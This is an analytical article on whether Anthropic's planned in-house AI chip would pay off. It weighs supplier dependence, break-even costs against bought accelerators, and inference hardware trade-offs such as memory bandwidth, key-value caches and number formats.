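Each additional kind of chip requires engineers to adapt and test every new version of Claude for it. The cost for each chip type is hard to estimate from outside. Anthropic evidently considers the extra work acceptable, because it has added AMD's chips to the three kinds it already used. Adding AMD's chips was probably cheaper than adding a chip of its own would be, because AMD maintains a compiler and kernel libraries for all its customers, whereas Anthropic would have to pay for the equivalent software itself.

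### Anthropic Direct

Custom chips also need data centres with enough power and cooling. Cloud providers choose the hardware in their own data centres, and Google or Amazon would have little reason to make room for an accelerator that competes with theirs. Anthropic has begun to arrange other space through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips directly and puts them in dedicated data centres that other companies build and run.

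Under the programme, Anthropic commits to the building and its power first and chooses the accelerators later, when its needs are "more certain", whereas a cloud contract combines the two decisions. Anthropic has a reason to reserve space early because customer demand has often exceeded its compute. The first of these data centres opened in 2026. Fluidstack, a data centre company, is among the firms that develop and operate sites for Anthropic.

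Anthropic expects Direct to take a growing share of its compute spending. It began signing the agreements around the end of September 2026, and the rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, according to Forlini. Its aims include replacing the expensive short-term compute and relying less on cloud providers that compete with it.

The contract lengths also suit a company that plans its own chip. Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom run for five years, while some of its agreements for power and buildings run for 20, so a building with a 20-year agreement could hold four successive sets of chips. If Anthropic's own chip is not ready when a site opens, the company can start with TPUs or GPUs and install its own when the first leases end.

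Modern accelerators differ in how much power each rack draws, how they are cooled and how cables connect them, so a hall built for one kind may need costly changes for another. Global Data Center Hub oversimplifies when it suggests that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. Anthropic can reduce the need for such changes by designing its chip to fit the racks and cooling it already has. Anthropic justifies Direct by cost and flexibility, and the connection with its own chip is an inference from how the programme works.

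Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025 and should have about 5 gigawatts in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who drew on reporting by The Information. Anthropic's own chip could supply part of that growth without replacing any chips it buys. But Anthropic also carries more of the risk in these data centers. Some of the contracts require it to pay for compute whether or not it uses it, and to cover uncapped gas costs for on-site power plants. These payments would still be due on schedule if its own chip were late.

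### Suppliers that are also rivals, owners and customers

Anthropic called its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex" in the prospectus. All three sell it compute, own shares in it, and buy its models for their own use or to include in their products. They also develop AI products that compete with Claude.

Anthropic warned investors that in a shortage, its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also "gain insight" into how Anthropic runs its business and how much compute it needs, which "could inform their competitive strategies". Amazon and Google can also learn which features of their chips matter most to Claude, because Anthropic's engineers work closely with those chips. Designing its own chip would let Anthropic keep some of this knowledge to itself, although it would still have to share a good deal with its design partner.

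Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Amazon and Google, held 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock after the offering, according to Zinner. Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12%, but Amazon can waive the cap. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Micron and an arm of TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Anthropic's chip project may need Micron to supply memory and TSMC to manufacture the chips.

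These shares give the suppliers little formal control, since their class carries no vote on general matters. Anthropic described holders of that class as "primarily strategic business partners". The contracts matter more, because they determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that holding these rights does not mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

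Anthropic's suppliers also depend on it, but to very different degrees. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) divided the yearly value of each supply contract by the supplier's revenue. The result was 63% for SpaceX and 39% for Broadcom, but only 4.1% for Google's parent company, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. Losing Anthropic as a customer would badly hurt SpaceX and Broadcom. The three big cloud companies could replace its payments much more easily, and they are also the suppliers that compete with it most directly.

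Amazon's investment gives it a stronger reason to treat Anthropic well. At the end of September, Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with it. If withholding chips hurt Anthropic, Amazon could lose more on its shares than it gained for its own AI products. The conflict of interest remains, but the investment makes deliberate obstruction less likely than readers might infer from the prospectus, which has to list every serious risk.

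### What the suppliers have paid for

Anthropic could hardly have grown this fast without these companies. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A year later the cost was 55% of a much larger revenue, and Downing estimates that most of the compute went to research. Anthropic attributed the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. So its long contracts have helped its finances while demand has grown, though they also limit its freedom.

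They would be a burden if demand fell, because many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little notice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in. To be able to pay even if growth disappoints, it plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. It also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and later kept about $117 billion from the share sales.

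Suppliers provided part of that money and have promised more. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale, and Anthropic can request another $10 billion from Google under certain conditions. Amazon invested about $5 billion under an April 2026 agreement and will provide up to $15 billion more in three steps. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic receives and deploys AMD's chips, and paid half of that when the private sale closed.

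The contracts support Anthropic's statement in August that its suppliers' hardware would remain central to its growth. Much of the financing also depends on using the suppliers' products. Broadcom's notes can fund only equipment that Broadcom leases to Anthropic, Amazon releases its money as Anthropic meets the compute capacity targets in their contracts, and AMD's investment depends on the delivery of AMD chips. Anthropic would have to fund its own chip from other sources, unless a design partner or foundry offered similar terms to win the work.

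## When an own chip costs less than a bought one

Anthropic has to pay for the design of its chip before it has a single one to use. It can then save money on each copy, because the price of a bought accelerator includes the supplier's profit. The savings cover the design cost only if Anthropic uses enough chips. The break-even number is

N = F / (r × p − c)

Here F is the fixed design cost, p is the price of a bought accelerator, c is the cost of making one own chip, and r is the useful work an own chip does relative to a bought one. N own chips cost F + c × N and do the work of r × N bought chips, which would cost r × p × N. Setting these two costs equal and solving for N gives the formula. If r × p is no greater than c, Anthropic never recovers the design cost, however many chips it makes.

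The fixed design cost covers expenses that don't depend on how many chips Anthropic makes, such as engineers' pay, design software, trial chips and the compiler. Reuters reported an industry estimate of roughly $500 million, which is the best public figure. Pay for the present team would be a very small part of that, since fifteen people at the top of the advertised salary range cost about $7 million a year before shares and benefits. Most of the money would go to additional staff, design partners and suppliers. Anthropic would also have to spend much of it again on each new generation.

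The cost per chip, c, includes manufacturing, memory, packaging and the design partner's profit. The relative work, r, is the hardest term to know in advance because it depends on how much Claude work the chip gets through, and peak speed is a poor guide to that. The first TPU reached only 3% of its peak on one of Google's own networks. For an own chip, r could fall below 1 because the software is immature, or rise above 1 because the chip suits Claude better than a general-purpose chip does.

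The formula should also include running costs, most simply by adding each chip's lifetime running cost to p and c. These additions cancel out if both chips do the same work per watt, but they raise the relative cost of an own chip that does less work per watt. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covers more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026). That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, or about 61,000 kilowatt-hours over five years, which would cost $4,900 at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

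### An illustrative programme

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $1 billion, p is $30,000, c is $12,000 and r is 0.7. Each own chip then replaces $21,000 of bought hardware and saves $9,000, so Anthropic recovers the design cost after about 111,000 chips. If each chip of either kind also uses $4,900 of electricity, the saving per own chip falls to about $7,500 and the number needed to break even rises to about 133,000.

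If r is 0.4, an in-house chip costs $12,000 to make and replaces only $12,000 of bought hardware, so the programme never saves money.

Delay can do nearly as much damage. If the market price falls 30% while Anthropic is still settling its design, p drops to $21,000 and the saving per chip to $2,700, which raises the break-even number to about 370,000. The 30% price cut removes 70% of the saving because the cost of making Anthropic's own chip stays the same. A new Nvidia accelerator that does 43% more work for the same price would have the same effect. Interest also adds to the amount Anthropic must recover. At the 9% rate on its Broadcom notes, $1 billion spent three years before the chips arrive becomes about $1.3 billion.

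These chip counts are small for Anthropic. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 111,000 chips need about 150 megawatts and 370,000 need about 500. That is 3% and 10% of the roughly 5 gigawatts Anthropic should have in 2026, and about 1% and 3% of the 15 gigawatts it should have in 2028, when its own chip might be ready. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, expects Anthropic to have more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Newer accelerators tend to draw more power than the average in the SpaceX deal, but even at twice the power, the smaller fleet would need only about 300 megawatts.

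### What real chips cost

The best public estimate of a chip's production cost is for Nvidia's B200, a GPU from its Blackwell generation. *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by the research group Epoch AI, adds up the cost of the parts. Epoch AI does not know most of the prices exactly, so it gives each one a plausible range and runs a simulation that draws from the ranges many times.

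The B200 has two large pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, each about 800 square millimetres. TSMC makes them on wafers that cost about $17,000 each. A wafer has room for about 65 pieces, and if 60% of them work, each good one costs about $435. The pair therefore costs less than $900, under 15% of the total production cost. High-bandwidth memory costs $2,900, and the packaging that joins memory and silicon costs $1,100. Most of the remaining $1,500 or so goes on circuit boards, power parts, testing, and the silicon and memory lost when packaging fails. The investment firm Raymond James also put the B200's production cost above $6,000, according to TechRadar.

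Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, but that prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip, Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI estimates the chip's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, at 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin is lower, at about 75%, according to Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs*. Epoch AI says most Blackwell revenue comes from larger assemblies, which probably carry lower margins than the chips inside them.

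Anthropic would have to pay more than $6,400 for a comparable chip, because its design partner would want a profit. Broadcom does not publish its margin on individual custom chips, so the formula is more useful for finding how much margin Anthropic could afford. A partner that keeps half the price would charge $12,800 for a chip that costs $6,400 to make. Compared with a $32,000 B200, and with r at 0.7, Anthropic's own chip would no longer save money once the partner's margin reached about 71%.

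The table uses the $500 million design cost throughout. The last row assumes a cheaper alternative to the B200.

| Price of bought chip | Cost of own chip | Relative work (r) | Saving per own chip | Chips to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32,000 | $6,400, no partner profit | 1.0 | $25,600 | 20,000 |
| $32,000 | $12,800, partner keeps half | 0.7 | $9,600 | 52,000 |
| $32,000 | $12,800, partner keeps half | 0.5 | $3,200 | 156,000 |
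| $20,000 (assumed) | $12,800, partner keeps half | 0.7 | $1,200 | 417,000 |

The design cost matters less than the other terms, though it gets the most press attention. Doubling it to $1 billion doubles the break-even number, while lowering r from 0.7 to 0.5 triples that number.

The last row is probably closest to Anthropic's real choice, because Anthropic already gets TPUs and Trainium chips, whose suppliers may well charge less than Nvidia for the same work. Anthropic keeps its TPU price secret, so outsiders don't know the right p to use in the formula. If Anthropic chose Broadcom as its partner, it could end up paying Broadcom's profit whether it rented TPUs or made its own chip. Making its own chip would then save it only Google's profit on the TPU.

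Some published calculations are much more optimistic. Live in the Future estimates that OpenAI would recover a $500 million design cost in 24 days, which implies savings of about $21 million a day. OpenAI could save that much only after years of design and manufacturing, once the chip runs a large part of its work.

Comparing an in-house chip with rented compute can also overstate the savings. 22V Research puts recent deals at about $16 million per megawatt a year, or about $22,000 a year for a GPU drawing 1.4 kilowatts. Five years' rent is therefore about $110,000, more than three times the price of a B200. But the rent also covers servers, networks, buildings, electricity and the provider's profit, and Anthropic would need most of those for its own chip.

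### Where the compute bill goes

Anthropic's compute costs in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times the $2.334 billion it recorded in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone they were nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

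Serving customers accounts for the smaller part of Anthropic's compute bill, less than a third by Downing's estimate. That fits Kahn's report that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion, about 27% of the total, on serving tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to customers in the first half. Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development, which is more than the entire compute bill. That figure almost certainly includes salaries and other costs, because R&D World gives $9.74 billion as Anthropic's total research and development expense for the half-year.

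The share of computing spending that goes to serving customers has been falling, even though the amount has grown. Kahn's figure was up 135% on the first half of 2025, so it must have been about $1 billion then, or 44% of a much smaller bill. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI estimated $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for training, which puts the customer share at about 40%. Epoch relied on press reports of Anthropic's projections near the end of the year, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the share fell in both comparisons.

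This matters if Anthropic's chip can do only inference for customers. At the first-half rate, that work costs about $4.8 billion a year. The illustrative fleet of 111,000 chips would do the work of about 78,000 bought ones, which would cost about $1.7 billion a year at 22V Research's rate. Anthropic's chip would therefore have to take over more than a third of customer inference to break even. The fleet of 370,000 would need about $5.7 billion of work a year, which is more than customer inference costs in total. Anthropic's rapid growth should ease this problem by the time a chip is ready, but a chip that could also do research work would be a safer investment.

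Reinforcement learning could provide much of that work. The model attempts a task such as fixing a program, software grades the attempts, and a training step adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model may make many attempts at each task, and every attempt is inference. Anthropic could generate the attempts on an inference chip and adjust the weights on other accelerators, as long as it regularly copied the updated weights to the inference chip. If half of the compute not used to serve customers went to these attempts, inference would make up about 63% of the first-half bill instead of 27%. That share is an assumption, but the example shows how much the accounting split between customers and research could understate demand for an inference chip.

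Nobody is waiting for most of these attempts, so a slow chip would suit them if it lowered the cost per attempt. Liu (2026), in *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs*, interpreted the reported project as putting cheaper inference ahead of top performance. In the formula, that means accepting a lower r to get a much lower c. A $6,000 chip with r at 0.5 would save $10,000 against a $32,000 B200, slightly more than the $12,800 chip with r at 0.7. But Anthropic would need 40% more of the slower chips for the same work, along with more racks and connections.

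### Capacity Anthropic must pay for anyway

The savings in the table apply only to compute that Anthropic has not yet committed to buy. If its own chips replaced capacity it must pay for under the minimum-spending contracts, the avoided price p would be zero, and Anthropic would lose the full cost of each chip.

Anthropic's own chip will probably have to beat the lower long-term price of compute, because Anthropic already plans to replace its expensive short-term compute through the Direct programme. The short-term compute made up about half of the third-quarter bill. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this spending was largely why Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

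Cheaper compute would still be valuable because Anthropic's prices are falling. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts cut its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72 over the same period, although the costly short-term capacity explains much of that drop.

The possible loss is also small next to the possible gain. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $500 million on compute in less than five days. If it eventually used a million of its own chips and saved $9,600 on each, as in the table's second row, it would save $9.6 billion before subtracting the design cost. Those chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts, less than a tenth of its expected 2028 capacity. Anthropic could therefore reasonably start the project even if it thought failure was more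 likely than success. However, it would need to cancel a poor design before ordering large numbers of chips, or it would lose the manufacturing cost as well.

### Would an own chip add to the supply?

Anthropic's own chip would compete with its suppliers' chips for scarce manufacturing, packaging and memory. Nvidia is a major competitor for all three. Epoch AI's cost model assigns Nvidia 63% to 70% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that the B200 uses, and assumes shipments of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units.

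The illustrative 111,000 chips Anthropic would need are only about 2% of those shipments. But small buyers may pay more for memory, since suppliers negotiate prices with each customer and the terms vary with volume and contract length. Memory is nearly half of the B200's production cost, so a bad contract could use up much of the saving.

If memory is the scarcest part, chips should be compared by work per gigabyte. With r at 0.7, an Anthropic-designed chip with the same memory as a B200 does 30% less work per gigabyte. Anthropic would then lose compute if the memory would otherwise have gone into a B200 for its own use, and would gain compute only if the memory would otherwise have gone to another company.

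Designing its own chip would give Anthropic more control over its supply. A cloud company that is short of chips can serve its own products first, whereas a foundry that had sold capacity to Anthropic would be making chips that only Anthropic could use. Using Samsung would help more than using TSMC, because Samsung's factories do not make most of the chips Anthropic buys now. To get either benefit, Anthropic would have to reserve capacity and memory before it knows how well its design works.

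### Bargaining with suppliers

Designing its own chip could save Anthropic money even if it made few of them. Suppliers have a reason to lower their prices when they know a customer can move some of its work elsewhere. At the third-quarter rate, a discount of about 1.3% on a year's compute would cover a $500 million design cost. Liu (2026), in *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*, expected the project to influence Anthropic's purchasing plans and possibly shift orders among the companies that help design custom chips.

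Anthropic can no longer negotiate much of that bill, because it has already agreed the terms of its largest contracts. It may have more room on the TPU order for 2028 to 2031, since the final payment depends partly on price. If Anthropic can still negotiate that price, one per cent off an order of at least $125 billion would save it at least $1.25 billion.

Anthropic also has a good deal of bargaining power already, because it can move work among four kinds of accelerator, and a fifth would add less than the second did. Suppliers know how long a chip takes to build, so they can judge how serious Anthropic's threat to make its own is. A team of 15 without a finished design is unlikely to win large discounts, though its engineers may already help Anthropic's negotiators judge whether a quoted price is reasonable.

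If Anthropic bargained successfully, the case for making its own chip in large numbers would weaken. If the threat of making one brought the price of a bought accelerator down from $32,000 to $20,000, the break-even number would rise from 52,000 to 417,000 chips. Anthropic might then do best to keep the design team and go on buying most of its chips, as long as suppliers still believed it could switch.

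Broadcom depends heavily on Anthropic's payments, so it has good reason to take the threat seriously. It could keep some of the business by lowering its prices for TPUs or by offering to help design Anthropic's chip. Amazon and Google have less reason to offer a discount.

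## Fitting the chip to the model

Much of the uncertainty about whether Anthropic's own chip would pay off lies in r, the useful work it does relative to a bought accelerator. Co-design is a way to raise r, but Anthropic has not published a specification, so outsiders can't say how well the chip will suit Claude or even which work it will do. The press expects an inference chip, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (November 2026) cites a report by The Information that the chips would help both train and run Claude. The article is weak evidence because it relies on a post on X and overlooks Anthropic's August confirmation of the project, but it is a reason to keep the question open.

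The arithmetic of inference is public, however, and it shows which designs would make sense.

### Prefill and decode

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple method for finding what limits a language model's speed. James Bradbury, now Anthropic's head of compute, was one of its ten authors. The team used the method to split a Google model with 540 billion weights across TPUs, but a chip designer can also use it to choose the hardware.

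Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the accelerator processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the accelerator can read each weight from memory once and apply it to every token. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. It can't begin a token until it has chosen the one before, so the accelerator has to read the weights again at every step.

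The model also has to refer back to earlier text. For each token it processes, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and stores them in memory so that it doesn't have to compute them again. At each decode step, it compares the current token with the stored keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then combines their values. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token, and the accelerator normally reads all of it at every step.

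### A worked example

Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at one byte per weight, and runs on hardware that reads 4 terabytes a second from memory and does 1,000 trillion operations a second. Not counting the cache, each decode step reads 100 gigabytes, which takes 25 milliseconds, so a single request gets at most 40 tokens a second. Each weight needs a multiplication and an addition, so a token needs 200 billion operations. These take 0.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

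An operator can use the idle units by serving many requests together. The hardware still reads each weight once per step, but applies it to every request. With 125 requests, the arithmetic also takes 25 milliseconds, and the hardware produces 5,000 tokens a second in total without slowing any customer. Beyond 125, arithmetic becomes the limit, and more requests only make each step longer.

Prefill reaches that limit with a single request. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes 400 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes only 25 milliseconds.

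Real accelerators need larger groups of requests than the example, whose hardware can do 250 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, put that figure at 591 for Nvidia's H100, 584 for the B200 and 626 for Google's Ironwood TPU. With one-byte weights, these chips need about 290 to 315 requests. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at high-precision arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory speed rose 17-fold.

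Many recent models make the problem worse because they divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256 experts. Requests served together need different experts, so each expert's weights are useful to only about one request in 32. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 using four-bit weights would then need about 4,700 simultaneous requests instead of 148. If each request had 32,000 tokens of context, a server with eight H100s would run out of memory for the requests' caches at about 2,200 requests.

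Large operators solve this by spreading the experts over many chips and sending each chip work from thousands of users. DeepSeek used 144 GPUs and reached 20% to 25% of their peak arithmetic speed, compared with about 0.6% for the same model on a single eight-GPU server. Anthropic has enough customers to do the same, so it doesn't need a chip that is efficient with only a few users.

The method gives the shortest time a step could take, and real steps take longer. Pope and colleagues ran their 540-billion-weight model on 64 TPUs that could together read its one-byte weights in about 7 milliseconds. With 64 requests, a step took 28.5 milliseconds, and communication between the chips probably caused much of the difference. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), an H100 running small models for a single request achieved only 27% of its peak memory speed, while Nvidia's much slower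 L4 achieved 81%. Faster memory therefore helps only if the rest of the chip and its software can keep up.

### What long contexts change

All the requests in a group share the weights, but each has its own cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the formula for its size:

cache = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

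The 2 stands for the keys and the values. Each head is a separate set of keys and values within a layer, and having several lets the model retrieve different kinds of information from the earlier text. A model with 80 layers, 8 such heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number stores about 328 kilobytes for every token.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a matching figure for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B stores 516 kilobytes per token. DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 kilobytes because it compresses the keys and values before saving them. Claude's figure is not public.

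The table adds the DeepSeek and Qwen caches to the worked example, with 125 requests served together.

| Context per request | Step time, 70 KB per token | Total tokens per second | Step time, 328 KB per token | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache left out | 25 ms | 5,000 | 25 ms | 5,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 27 ms | 4,600 | 35 ms | 3,500 |
| 10,000 tokens | 47 ms | 2,700 | 127 ms | 980 |
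| 100,000 tokens | 245 ms | 510 | 1,049 ms | 120 |

At 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the hardware produces a tenth of its original output with the smaller cache and a fortieth with the larger one. Serving more requests together no longer solves the problem, because each extra request adds its own cache to read as well as 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic. Reading a cache of more than 800 megabytes takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory speed is the limit however many requests the hardware serves. DeepSeek-V3's cache reaches that size at about 11,400 tokens and Qwen's at about 2,400.

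The caches also have to fit in memory. In the table's last row, the larger caches take up 4.1 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 22 Ironwood TPUs before adding any weights. An operator would have to use more chips or serve fewer requests at once, and either would raise the cost of each token. Customers who give Claude a large code base or a long set of documents are therefore much more expensive to serve than those who ask short questions. A chip designer needs to know how many customers of each kind the chip will serve, and Anthropic has that information.

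### Memory and arithmetic

For decode, a designer should spend more on memory speed and less on arithmetic. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) likewise concludes that a watt used to read memory during decode produces more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic.

High-bandwidth memory is the usual choice, but it is expensive. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte and per unit of speed rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell to about half its 2022 level over a similar period, before shortages raised the price of all memory in 2026.

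A designer could instead keep the weights in SRAM, the very fast memory on the processor itself. Such a system answers very quickly but needs a lot of hardware for each model. SRAM takes up so much silicon that the chip designer Groq fitted only 230 megabytes on each of its chips, and Yuan and Long calculate that holding DeepSeek-R1 in four-bit form would take about 1,700 of them.

The paper recommends the opposite, a slower chip with a lot of ordinary memory, and promotes a particular company's product. That product would be a poor fit for Anthropic because, by the paper's own figures, a million DeepSeek-R1 tokens cost about $12 on it and $21 on a single eight-GPU server, but only $0.26 on a busy cluster of 96 GPUs.

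Two newer kinds of memory could eventually change these trade-offs. A stack of high-bandwidth flash would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a similar stack of today's memory, and deliver data at the same rate once a read had started. But flash wears out when a chip writes to it often, and each read is slow to start, so it would suit the weights, which stay fixed during inference, but not the cache, which changes with every token. Putting processors directly underneath the memory would cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two or three but make the chip harder to cool. Ma and Patterson present both as research directions, so a project that started in 2026 probably can't rely on either for its first chip.

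A chip built for decode needs less arithmetic capacity, but cutting it saves little money. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which an H100 with half its arithmetic capacity took only 22% longer over decode. Epoch AI estimates that the silicon that does the arithmetic makes up less than 15% of the B200's production cost, so halving it would save about 7%. The larger benefit is lower power use, which lets an operator fit more chips into the same data centre. However, the chip would be worse at prefill and training.

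### Number formats

Using fewer bits for each weight reduces the amount of data to read. With four-bit weights, the model in the example shrinks to 50 gigabytes and a decode step takes 12.5 milliseconds. When Pope and colleagues changed from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, time per token fell from 36.9 to 28.5 milliseconds with 64 requests, with no noticeable loss of quality. The gain mostly disappeared with very large groups of requests, because arithmetic then limited the speed and their software still did it in 16 bits.

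To speed up the arithmetic too, the chip has to use short formats for the intermediate results as well as the weights. This is harder because, in large models, a few of these results are often about 100 times larger than the rest. For example, if an 8-bit format has to cover values from −100 to 100, the values it can represent are about 0.8 apart, so a typical value of 0.3 rounds to zero.

Patel and Singh write that software can either keep the few large values in a longer format or rescale the numbers so that the large values no longer set the range for everything else. Both remedies work best if the chip has circuits for several formats and for rescaling small groups of numbers separately.

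Each numeric format the chip supports takes up silicon and gives the team more to check, but leaving one out removes an option for later models. If a future Claude loses accuracy in four bits and the chip handles longer formats slowly, much of the expected saving disappears. Anthropic evidently expects debate about this, because its advertisement for chip engineers lists defending the chip's "numeric format strategy" against the alternatives as a typical task.

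### Links between chips

A large model needs many chips, and they have to exchange results within every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculated how long this exchange could take for DeepSeek-V3. They assumed that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each one to nine experts. A token's data is about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. That comes to about 6 megabytes, which takes 121 microseconds to send over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second.

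The chips alternate between two groups of requests to keep the hardware busy, so each layer takes at least twice as long, or 242 microseconds. The model has 61 layers, so each token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, and each user gets at most 67 tokens a second. With links that carry 900 gigabytes a second, as in one of Nvidia's large systems, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens a second. No one has reached that speed in practice, since the calculation ignores most other delays.

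Those other delays matter more as links get faster. At 900 gigabytes a second, each exchange takes under 7 microseconds, so a fixed delay of another 7 would halve the speed. Ma and Patterson therefore recommend that designers of decode hardware reduce delay before adding capacity. They suggest connecting the chips so that messages pass through fewer of them, though the network may then carry less data in total. Training depends more on that total, so a network built for decode may be worse for training. Links also compete with memory connections for space along the edges of the chip.

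### One chip or two

Since prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory speed, a company could design a separate chip for each. Zhang and colleagues simulated two such chips based on the H100. Their prefill chip had larger grids of arithmetic cells and used the cheaper memory found in graphics cards. It was 8% faster at prefill than the H100 and cost 52% less. Their decode chip kept the fast memory but had less arithmetic hardware. It achieved 97% of the H100's decode performance with a 28% lower power rating. Clusters that combined the two chips cost 19% to 41% less than the alternatives for the same performance.

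These savings don't include the cost of designing a second chip, which could be several hundred million dollars. Each request's cache has to move from one chip to the other. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's cache is 7 gigabytes and would take 0.14 seconds to move over a link of 50 gigabytes a second. LLaMA's would take one second. The operator also has to decide how many chips of each kind to buy, and customers may later send longer prompts or want longer answers than it planned for.

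Anthropic could get some of the benefit by designing only one chip, for decode, and leaving prefill to the TPUs and GPUs it has already ordered, which have plenty of arithmetic capacity. The two kinds of chip would have to be close together, preferably in the same building. Anthropic could arrange that more easily in the data centres it leases directly than in Google's or Amazon's. Anthropic has not said that it plans to split the work this way.

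If Anthropic also wants the chip to train Claude, it can't cut the arithmetic capacity nearly as far, because training, like prefill, processes many tokens at once. A chip for both training and inference would be closer to the accelerators Anthropic already buys and would gain less from co-design.

### The model may change first

A chip takes years to develop and then has to stay in service for several more, while AI companies release new models every few months. Anthropic therefore has to settle the chip's design before it knows what most of the models it will run will look like. Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips do best with stable, high-volume workloads. Anthropic has the volume, but it is much less clear that its workload will be stable.

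Groq and Cerebras, another chip company, misjudged how much memory models would need. Both built processors that kept everything in on-chip memory. That was reasonable when they started about a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew that memory, and both companies had to add external memory, according to Ma and Patterson.

The history of the cache shows how hard such predictions are. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, stores about 4.7 megabytes per token, 67 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. But contexts grew over the same period, so a full context takes up almost as much memory in DeepSeek-V3 (about 9 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens) as in GPT-3 (9.7 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens). A designer who had foreseen only the compression might have built a chip with too little memory, and nobody in 2020 could have relied on longer contexts to offset it almost exactly.

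The next changes to models could favor different kinds of hardware. Researchers are working on models that use only part of the earlier text or keep a fixed-size summary of it, and either approach would reduce the amount of cache to read. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* proposes a new way to divide work between chips for this general kind of model. Diffusion, the method behind many image generators, would be a bigger change. A diffusion model drafts all its output at once and then improves it over several passes, so it mainly needs arithmetic. If Claude moved to diffusion, a chip that had given up arithmetic for memory speed would suit it poorly.

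Anthropic's best defence against this risk is knowing its own plans for Claude, whereas Nvidia has to guess what hundreds of customers will want. In its advertisement for a programme manager, Anthropic says it wants compromises between the chip and model teams to be coordinated decisions "rather than late surprises".

Anthropic can also change the model to suit the chip, as well as the chip to suit the model. Pope and colleagues increased the number of attention heads in their model from 48 to 64 so it would divide evenly over 64 chips. This added 18 billion weights and some wasted arithmetic, but the benefit of the more even division outweighed both. DeepSeek went further and designed its compressed cache, its experts and its number formats around the limits of Nvidia GPUs it could not alter.

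Anthropic knows its own plans, but not what its research will find. If its researchers discovered a much better kind of model that ran poorly on the new chip, the company would almost certainly use that model anyway and accept the loss on the hardware. Claude also has to run on the suppliers' chips, which will do most of the computing for years. A change that helped Anthropic's chip but slowed Claude on the others could easily cost more than it saved, so Anthropic has less freedom to shape the model around its own chip than a company with only one kind of chip.

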